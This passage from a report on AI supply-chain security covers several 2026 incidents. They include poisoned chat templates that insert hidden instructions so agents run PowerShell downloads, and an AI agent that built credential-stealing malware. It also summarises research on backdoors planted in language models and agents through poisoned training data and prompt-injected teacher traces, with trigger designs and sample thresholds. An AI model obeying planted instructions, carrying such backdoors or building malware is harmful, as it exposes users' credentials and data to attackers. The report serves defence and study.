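| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | A prompt asking the user to confirm |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

Only Hugging Face had documented automated scanning, and none of the five isolated custom code while it loaded. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited the code.

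The researchers also ran code-analysis tools on the repositories. One tool flagged 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, but 78% of its warnings concerned a minor programming habit. Another found more serious patterns, chiefly unsafe use of pickle, in 4.6%. Malware signatures matched files in 7.0%, but most of those matches were for a 3D-graphics file format and are not evidence of malware. The study shows how often publishers ask users to trust their code, but provides little evidence of how often they abuse that trust.

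To learn what developers think of the risk, Siddiq and colleagues read 612 forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes about the consent settings. Many writers wanted a model to load and could not get the setting to work. Some refused to enable it on principle, or worked for organisations whose rules forbade it. Others misunderstood it, thinking that it allowed the library to read a model's metadata or confusing it with pinning a revision. A consent check does little to protect users who misunderstand what they are consenting to. People post when something has gone wrong, so the sample cannot show how common these mistakes are among developers in general.

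### What the end of loading scripts changed

Zhao and colleagues describe dataset loading scripts as running by default at the time of the MalHug study. Hugging Face then required users to turn on trust_remote_code to run them. It also switched off its website's preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. In July 2025, version 4.0.0 of the Datasets library removed support for scripts. The library now stops with an error when it finds one, and no setting makes it continue.

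This removed the most direct way for a dataset to run a command. With a current version of the library, the pump manufacturer's engineer can no longer start a stranger's script by loading a dataset, even if she would have clicked through any warning.

Older versions still run scripts, however, and some users went back to them because popular datasets no longer loaded. A reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* recommended installing a version below 4.0.0, which restores access to the data but also brings back the old risk. A reply in *Cannot load Conll2003* offered a better solution, a copy of the same dataset without a script, though users would still have to decide whether to trust whoever made the copy.

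The change also doesn't fix flaws in the programs that read data files, such as the HDF5 reader that exposed Hugging Face's secrets. It doesn't affect models, which can still include custom code. A table of text with no executable code can still contain poisoned examples.

### Whether to allow custom code

Hugging Face could drop loading scripts because nearly any dataset can be converted into a table once, after which nobody needs the script, but a new model architecture can't be reduced to numbers in the same way. Without custom code, every user would have to rewrite the model's program from the research paper or wait for the library's maintainers to add it. Siddiq and colleagues consider rewriting impractical in many cases. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment also need the original code, since a rewritten version may differ in small ways that change the results.

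These reasons justify writing custom code more than they justify running it on a workstation full of keys. A researcher can run it on an isolated machine and get the same results. Pinning a revision is safer and also helps reproducibility, because an experiment is hard to repeat if its code can change between loads. Siddiq and colleagues want the platforms to go further and isolate untrusted code by default. Many of the developers they studied asked for new architectures to be added to the official libraries, which would make the consent setting unnecessary for those models. Adding them takes time, so the pressure to accept custom code is greatest just after a release, when few people outside the publisher have examined the code.

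The pump manufacturer can refuse all custom code for its help-desk assistant and lose little, because more than 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face have none and the company doesn't need an experimental architecture. It should still load models on a machine without keys, because refusing remote code did not protect users with the kernels package between August 2025 and March 2026.

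## Malicious model repositories found in 2026

Attackers published malicious models on Hugging Face several times in 2026, and the campaigns compared here did not depend on a flaw in a loading library. In May the AI security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that carried a password stealer. On 24 November the software security company JFrog reported credential-stealing models that an AI agent had built. Three days later Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, described five malicious model files on the site of the security project Malspark. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, which used different methods:

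| | Privacy Filter copy | Models built by an AI agent | Mir2k's two models | timdedid's three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | OpenAI's name; a high download count | The name of a well-known model | An "uncensored" model | An "uncensored" model for security work |
| What the victim had to do | Run a script by hand | Allow custom code during loading | Paste a command that the model printed | Give the model to an agent that can run commands |
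| What ran | A password stealer for Windows | Python code that collected secrets | A remote-control program for Windows | A downloaded script that nobody has recovered |
| What it sought | Passwords, login cookies, SSH keys, cryptocurrency | Keys in the server's settings; Kubernetes tokens | Passwords, cryptocurrency, control of the machine | Unknown |
| How it came to light | HiddenLayer examined a trending repository | The agent's test run published its own secrets | Düzgün scanned the whole hub | Düzgün scanned the whole hub |

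### Lures

The attackers behind the May repository copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. Nobody knows how many real people downloaded it. The pump manufacturer's engineer looked at a download counter before she opened her files, but in this case the counter helped make the malicious repository look trustworthy.

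Mir2k and timdedid offered "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Company security teams have a reason to want one. In July, Hugging Face's investigators switched to an open model because commercial models refused to analyse the attack. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that uncensored models are not malicious as such, but that users often have to trust whoever altered them as well as the original developer. Mir2k, a new account, had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected but unreleased models, presumably to catch searches on release day.

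### Code that the victim had to allow

Safe file formats and consent checks did not protect users from the Privacy Filter copy, because its instructions asked them to run a script themselves. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what ran without changing the repository. The command worked only on Windows and failed silently elsewhere, so it would have run on an engineer's Windows workstation but not on a rented Linux server.

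The models that JFrog found relied mainly on trust_remote_code, the setting users turn on to allow custom code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's report, notes that the attacker also included malicious pickle files and a malicious template. PyTorch's default settings have blocked such pickles since version 2.6, and Transformers restricts what templates can do. A company that left trust_remote_code off and kept its software current would have been safe from these models.

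JFrog is highly confident that the builder was ARTEX, an AI agent made to attack computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine. The malware worked and posted the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

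The malware sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, much as the agents in the July break-in had done. In April, Satou (2026) reported in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* that the operator of a malicious JavaScript package also stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. ThreatRoundup advises blocking uploads to Hugging Face from servers that load models.

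### Chat templates that reach an agent's tools

The timdedid models matter most for companies that build agents, although they made up only 482 of the 2,428 downloads Düzgün counted. They came as GGUF files, the usual format for running a model on one's own computer. GGUF has no known way to run an author's code during loading, and nothing happened when a user opened one of these files.

The attack was in the chat template, which can add words that never appear in the chat window. The template in the timdedid files checked the user's latest message for a very common phrase. When it found the phrase, it inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. If the model followed the instruction, it would issue a tool request that the agent's software would carry out.

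This backdoor has a trigger, and from the tool request onward it works like a learned backdoor. The loading controls described earlier do not stop it, because no forbidden code runs on the machine until the agent runs it. The outcome depends on whether the agent is allowed to fetch and run programs.

Nobody has shown that the attack worked on a real user. KIberblick notes that it needed both a model that obeyed and an agent with permission to run the command. All three files were identical copies of a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for an agent. The idea is sound, however. Düzgün cites Fogel and colleagues (2026), who tested template attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them, including attacks with trigger phrases and attacks that took over an agent's tool calls. Because the trigger was such a common phrase, users would type it themselves, and the attacker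 never had to send them anything. But this also meant that an obedient agent would try to run the script repeatedly, which makes the attack easier to notice in a log of tool calls.

Mir2k's templates targeted people instead of agents. They instructed the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell. If the user pasted that line into a terminal, it extracted a Windows program hidden after the weights in the model file, where loading software never reads. The program could log keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

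Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates with malicious ones on 26 November. Someone who reviewed a template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Pinning that revision would have kept out the later template, although the file would still have contained the inactive hidden program.

### Templates compared with learned backdoors

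A template is much easier to poison than a set of weights because it takes a text editor instead of a training run. A later edit can also change the attack, as Mir2k's did. However, a poisoned template is much easier to detect than poisoned weights. Pillar Security, which described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, argues that anyone who reads a template can see the added conditions, but that few people treat templates as code that affects security. In January 2026, Pillar counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face, of which about 2,600 had distinct templates. A company that uses a handful of models could read every template, or replace each one with a copy it has already reviewed.

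The pump manufacturer should do this even though it fine-tunes its model, because fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the template unchanged. Düzgün points out that a Safetensors or PyTorch model also comes with a template, in a file beside the weights, so avoiding GGUF doesn't remove the problem.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available that day from Ollama, another service for sharing models. The copy's fingerprint matched that of the malicious file exactly, and its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the repositories would also have left in place any copies that companies had already saved.

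### From one developer's keys to a company network

None of these reports names a company that lost control of its network. The path from a stolen key to an internal system therefore has to be pieced together, partly from other attacks:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malware collects keys and sends them out | Observed | HiddenLayer watched the stealer send data from a test machine; the AI agent's malware exposed the agent's own keys |
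| The thief logs in to the company's systems as the developer | Inferred | The stealer took the right kinds of credentials, but no report describes their use against a company |
| The thief changes the developer's code | Observed elsewhere | A different campaign used a stolen access token |
| Colleagues run the changed code, which creates new footholds | Inferred | This would follow if nobody noticed the change |
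| Stolen keys open further machines | Observed elsewhere | The July break-in at Hugging Face |

A thief who copies a browser's session cookie, which keeps a user logged in, may be able to enter the account without the second login factor. HiddenLayer therefore advises victims to treat browser sessions as stolen even if they had saved no password. One infected machine can also expose many accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites the threat-intelligence firm KELA, which traced at least 347 million credentials to about 3.9 million infected machines, or roughly 89 per machine.

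A campaign against users of AI coding assistants provides the evidence for the code-changing step. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that researchers found malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November, 20 of which belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token was stolen. The article does not explain how the thief got the token, so it supports only the code-changing step. Elastic's account of the July break-in supports the last step, but that intruder started on a production server, and a developer's laptop may hold fewer useful keys than that server, or more.

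A company can break this chain even after an infection. Keys that expire quickly may be useless by the time a thief tries them, and a second person who reviews code changes may notice what the thief has added.

### How rare such models are

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones, about one in 655,000. A company that opened 200 models at random would have had a 0.03% chance of opening a malicious one. The rate is low partly because the count covers only GGUF files, which most repositories don't have. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, which gives a rate of about one in 45,000 among those repositories.

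Other counts come out higher, mainly because they measure different things. *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, and its definition includes templates that suppress content. The Next Web (2026) reports figures from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, which include anything "unsafe or suspicious":

| Count | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
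| Düzgün, all model repositories | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | 5 of 226,310 | 1 in 45,000 |
| *Canary*, malicious templates in GGUF models | 24 of 185,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Protect AI, models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 of more than 4 million | About 1 in 77 |

The Protect AI figure is a poor measure of the number of attackers. A model's file format can make it unsafe even if nobody put malware in it, and working malware may be a demonstration. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an outsider remote control of the machine and apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. The researcher who examined them thought they looked like a test of a new method.

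Düzgün's figure has the opposite weakness, because a one-day scan misses repositories the hub has already removed. By the day of the scan, the Privacy Filter copy had been gone for months, and Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days earlier. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a fake model that had 108 downloads in the three days before its discovery. Many malicious repositories may be uploaded and removed between scans.

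The scan also covered only models. Three days later, attackers were posting pages on Hugging Face that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors to a password stealer. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports at least 3,501 of these pages in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts small applications. The same attackers also created 201 model repositories, but these held fake pages or were empty.

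Downloads are a better measure of exposure than repositories, since one popular malicious repository can do more harm than a thousand that nobody opens. Even so, the title of Düzgün's post calls more than 2,400 downloads "victims", though Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Most people who downloaded the files may never have pasted the command or connected an agent, and the number of infected computers is unknown.

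### What the scan could not see in the weights

Düzgün's scanner reads templates and looks for hidden data without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor trained into them would remain. The count of five repositories therefore covers only poisoned templates and hidden programs, and can't be used to estimate how many public models have learned backdoors.

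The four campaigns used scripts, programs and templates, and the reports on them describe no attack on a company through a learned backdoor. The reports cover malicious repositories and include no survey of break-ins at companies, so they do not establish whether such an attack has happened. A victim might not recognise one, because the agent would use valid credentials and the file would pass a malware scan.

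Attackers may also have had little reason to try learned backdoors, since poisoning a template takes almost no effort and few companies read templates. A learned backdoor would become more attractive if companies began to check templates, provided that an attacker could install it easily and rely on it to work.

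## How few poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining, the first long phase in which a model learns from web text, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To poison 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

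*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford University's OATML group.

### 250 documents among billions of tokens

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, which produced 72 models, each trained on between 6 and 260 billion tokens.

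The team used a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure this during pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text had visibly deteriorated.

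The attack failed on all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the final increase is about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes are hard to tell apart.

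The timing is stronger evidence that the count matters. The 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents, whether the total amount of training text was half the standard amount, the standard amount or double it.

The team then tried to make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. It needed more of them when each batch contained many, perhaps because it then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

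### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Few companies pretrain a model, so the fine-tuning experiments matter more to the pump manufacturer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with public weights, on a mixture of three kinds of example:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers
- harmful requests that the assistant refuses
- harmful requests containing the trigger, which the assistant answers

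The last kind of example is the poison, which teaches the model to stop refusing when the trigger appears. The researchers varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, shuffled it and trained on each example once. They repeated each setting five times. A given number of poisoned examples produced about the same attack success rate in the largest datasets as in the smallest.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, although this model needed more of them than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

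The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German-switching backdoor, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Training on 100,000 pairs was expensive, so most results at that size come from a single run, and the exact threshold there is uncertain.

For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a formula in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

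$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent of $n$, so the size of the dataset soon makes little difference. According to this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep an 80% success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker would need 100 times as many. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the weak dependence on $n$ is more reliable than any exact number.

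They do not fully explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but a plausible reason is that each one strengthens the link between the trigger and the behaviour the attacker wants. An ordinary help-desk ticket doesn't contain the trigger, so training the model to answer it correctly does little to weaken that link, and training on another 99,000 tickets may not weaken it much either.

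The company's training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. But a low learning rate is a poor defence because the model also learns its intended task more slowly.

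The Llama experiments may understate how many examples an attacker must plant. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, which the assistant refused. A company's own tickets may contain no such refusals, and an attacker who had to supply them would need to plant twice as many rows.

The backdoors were hard to notice. The researchers closely examined one Llama model they had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. A phrase resembling the trigger activated the backdoor 7% of the time. The model scored higher on three standard reasoning tests than a model fine-tuned without poison, so the company could not have detected the backdoor from benchmark scores.

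### What reading rows by hand would catch

Suppose the pump manufacturer's engineer checks a dataset by reading rows chosen at random, and that it contains 50 poisoned rows:

| | 1,000 clean rows | 100,000 clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Chance that 100 random rows include a poisoned one | 99% | 5% |
| Rows to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | About 60 | About 5,800 |

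At a minute per row, she needs an hour to check the small dataset and more than two working weeks to check the large one. The extra clean rows make the poison harder for her to find but barely weaken its effect on the model.

She also has to recognise a poisoned row. A harmful question with a helpful answer would stand out among help-desk tickets, but not every attack needs one. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used poisoned rows whose answers contained nothing harmful to train models to comply with harmful requests. A filter for harmful answers would have missed these rows. The backdoor worked after some tens of poisoned examples, largely regardless of whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 rows and whether the model had 1 or 8 billion parameters, which supports the near-constant count.

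### When clean rows make the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes a backdoor that appeared only when clean data was added to the poisoned data. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps had no effect, so longer training did not explain the change.

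Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists which one is linked to German, and it tends to link German to the task. The backdoor then does not activate on other kinds of question. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the influence of German, so only the name can explain that influence in the poisoned lists.

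This could mislead a careful company. The pump manufacturer might fine-tune a test model on only the public help-desk conversations, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by adding its own 30,000 tickets. The effect was strongest when clean examples resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, as these tickets would. But Clarke and colleagues mostly used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, and below a minimum number the effect did not appear, however much clean data they added.

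The finding is compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues always included contrasting examples without the trigger in their datasets, which may be why adding more clean data changed so little.

### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after the poisoned examples did weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack success rate was close to zero after a further 100,000 harmless examples. A similar amount of clean data made little difference when they shuffled the poisoned examples into it, probably because poisoned examples then kept appearing until the end of training. Companies normally shuffle their data, so clean examples are unlikely to remove a backdoor within the same run.

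In the Pythia experiments, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. More targeted training worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But a company could write such examples only if it knew what the backdoor does.

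### How the number changes with the model and the task

Before the October 2025 results, researchers had asked whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and for political bias, but not for the only backdoor they tested, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt stated a later year.

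Unlike the other models, Google's Gemma-2 models were less susceptible at larger sizes. Without them, the trend toward greater susceptibility in larger models was significant for almost every test, but leaving out the only series that doesn't fit is weak support for a general rule. Because the datasets were all the same size, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so the experiment could not show which mattered. It does suggest why the number needed might stay constant as models grow. Larger models train on more clean text, which may dilute the poison a little, but they also learn from fewer examples.

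The number varies considerably between set-ups. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned adapters for a small model used to detect prompt injection. The backdoor's success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. A larger model from the same family needed only 15, while a smaller adapter reached just 53% with 25. Lelle kept the amount of clean data fixed, so these results don't show whether the threshold depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

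Harder behaviours seem to need more poison. Pallakonda and colleagues could not install their tool-call backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens produced an agent that ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as clean data is added to a given set-up, not that 250 documents or 50 rows will install every behaviour in every model.

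The rule also doesn't cover general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that models became worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data grew. For a company worried that bad data will make its assistant worse at everything, the percentage of bad data still matters.

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against concluding from the gibberish experiment that 250 documents could make one of those larger models steal data. But many companies fine-tune models about as large as those in the experiments, so the difference in size gives them little reason to discount the findings.

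An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle in pretraining, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can insert poisoned text through public discussion pages, and developed a method to estimate how much planted text survives web crawling and data cleaning.

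The obstacle is different for fine-tuning data. A contractor who writes some of the examples can add poisoned ones directly, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Someone who publishes a whole dataset controls every row and only has to persuade a company to use it.

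## Backdoors in agents trained to use company tools

Souly and colleagues counted the poisoned examples needed to change what a model writes. Agents learn from a different kind of data, recordings of completed work that show what the agent read, which tool it used and what came back. In May 2026, Boisvert and colleagues from several universities and the workflow software company ServiceNow presented *Malice in Agentland* at the ACM CAIS conference. The study tested whether planted recordings could teach an agent to send its users' data to a stranger. In the tool-use experiments, 100 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 were enough.

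### What a training trace teaches

Developers call such a recording a trace. It begins with the user's request $g$ and then alternates between observations and actions:

$$g,\; o_1,\; a_1,\; o_2,\; a_2,\; \dots,\; o_T,\; a_T$$

An observation $o$ is whatever the agent reads next, such as a customer record from a database or the text of a web page. An action $a$ is the agent's response, usually a tool call with its details filled in. For a password reset at the pump manufacturer, the trace would contain the employee's message, a search of the staff directory, the entry it returned, the reset and a closing reply.

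During fine-tuning, the model receives the history $h_t$ at each step $t$ (everything up to and including the observation $o_t$) and learns to reproduce the recorded action $a_t$, whether or not that action served the user. If a harmful call follows a certain observation often enough, the model learns to make that call after that observation, just as it learns to look up a customer before changing an order.

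The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is its policy, $\pi$. With $a^*$ again standing for the action the attacker wants, the ideal backdoored policy is

$$\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(h_t) = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } o_t \text{ contains the trigger} \\ \pi_{\text{clean}}(h_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training only approximates this. The condition depends on the latest observation, so the agent returns to its job after the harmful call. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, illustrates this with a product manager who asks an office agent to draft a strategy memo and gives it unpublished financial figures. While researching a competitor, the agent opens a blog containing a hidden, innocent-looking paragraph that triggers the backdoor. The agent sends the manager's whole request to the attacker's server, then finishes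 the memo, so the manager has no reason to look further.

### Two benchmarks and three ways in

The researchers used two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up accounts and change orders. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on working copies of ordinary websites. In both, the harmful action was to send data to an outside address. The τ-bench agent sent the customer's personal details, and the WebArena agent sent the user's request.

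To create the τ-bench training data, the researchers had a large model, Qwen-2.5-72B, attempt 500 shop tasks ten times each. They kept only the successful attempts, about 4,000 traces, and used them to train smaller models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on web traces from a published collection. A company building its own agent would do much the same.

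An attacker could plant a backdoor at three points. The first is the training data, such as a public dataset to which the attacker has contributed traces. The second is the base model, which may contain a backdoor before the company starts its own training. The third is a website or tool that the large teacher model uses while it records traces, an attack the researchers call environment poisoning.

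### From 80 to 100 poisoned traces

With poison placed directly in the τ-bench data, the attack success rate rose very suddenly:

| Poisoned traces among about 4,000 | Share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |

Adding twenty poisoned traces turned a backdoor that almost never worked into one that almost always did. A company that tested an agent trained on 80 poisoned traces, even with the correct trigger, would probably have concluded that the data was harmless. The ServiceNow article reports that poisoning as little as 2% of the traces could give a success rate above 80%. The 80 traces in the table are also 2%, but the backdoor almost never worked with them, so the reported success rate does not hold for every set-up.

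Model size affected the result too. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks each model completed, followed by its attack success rate:

| Training | τ-bench, 3 billion parameters | τ-bench, 7 billion parameters | WebArena, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% / – | 22.6% / – | 11.1% / – |
| Clean traces only | 36.8% / – | 41.7% / – | 17.5% / – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% / 47.0% | 35.4% / 99.7% | 17.1% / 99.0% |
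| 25% poisoned | 34.5% / 99.7% | 36.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% / 100% | 39.1% / 100% | 16.2% / 39.8% |

With 5% of the traces poisoned, or about 200, the backdoor worked less than half as often in the smaller τ-bench model as in the larger one. The 100-trace threshold therefore does not hold for all agents. None of the poisoned models in the table performed the harmful action without the trigger.

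The figure in the bottom right corner is low because of how the researchers chose which checkpoint to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and they picked the one that completed the most ordinary tasks, as a company would. That checkpoint happened to have a weaker backdoor. Other checkpoints from the same run had a perfect attack success rate but were slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Choosing the most capable checkpoint gave no such protection at 5% or 25%.

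The backdoor also worked when models trained on poisoned shop traces were given airline tasks, which those traces did not cover. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, the trigger worked 82% of the time in the larger model but only 1% of the time in the smaller one. When 50% were poisoned, it worked 98% of the time in the larger model and 55% in the smaller one. A dataset about a different kind of business could therefore plant a backdoor in the pump manufacturer's assistant, although the backdoor might not carry over in a small model.

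### Why ordinary performance tests showed nothing wrong

The ServiceNow article says that backdoored agents improved at normal tasks, so a developer might pick the compromised model because it looked better. The table supports this if the backdoored agents are compared with the untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter τ-bench model completed 22.6% of tasks before training and between 35% and 39% afterward.

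But most of that gain came from the clean traces. All six poisoned τ-bench models in the table scored 2 to 7 points below the model of the same size trained on clean traces alone. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but the fact that all six are in the same direction suggests that the poison lowered scores slightly. The company can't measure this drop because it has only the mixed dataset, so it would see a score of 36% without knowing that 42% was possible.

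A performance test consists of ordinary tasks, which don't contain the backdoor's trigger. Adding more of them makes the score more precise and would eventually reveal any bad habits the model has learned, but it doesn't make the backdoor any more likely to appear.

### Poison that the company records itself

Environment poisoning should concern companies that avoid public datasets and record their own traces. In the τ-bench version, the attacker controlled one of the teacher model's tools. The tool looked like a routine logging service, but its replies contained instructions to pass on customer details. In the WebArena version, the instructions were in a part of a web page that people could not see but the agent read. The teacher followed the instructions, completed its task and produced a trace that looked like good work.

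The standard practice of discarding failed attempts does not remove these poisoned traces, because they record successful attempts. After training on data with 5% of the traces poisoned this way, the larger τ-bench model (7 billion parameters) leaked data on every triggered attempt. It still completed 43.8% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. On WebArena, poisoning 2.3% of the traces was enough for an attack success rate of 91.7%.

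The attack works only if the teacher follows instructions it finds in web pages and tool replies. A teacher that resisted prompt injection would record fewer poisoned traces, and one confined to company-controlled copies of websites would never load the hostile page. The pump manufacturer could have its teacher practise on an internal copy of the ticket system, with invented customers and no access to the open web. The practice would be somewhat less realistic, but the help desk's work is mostly internal anyway.

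### A backdoor that was there before training

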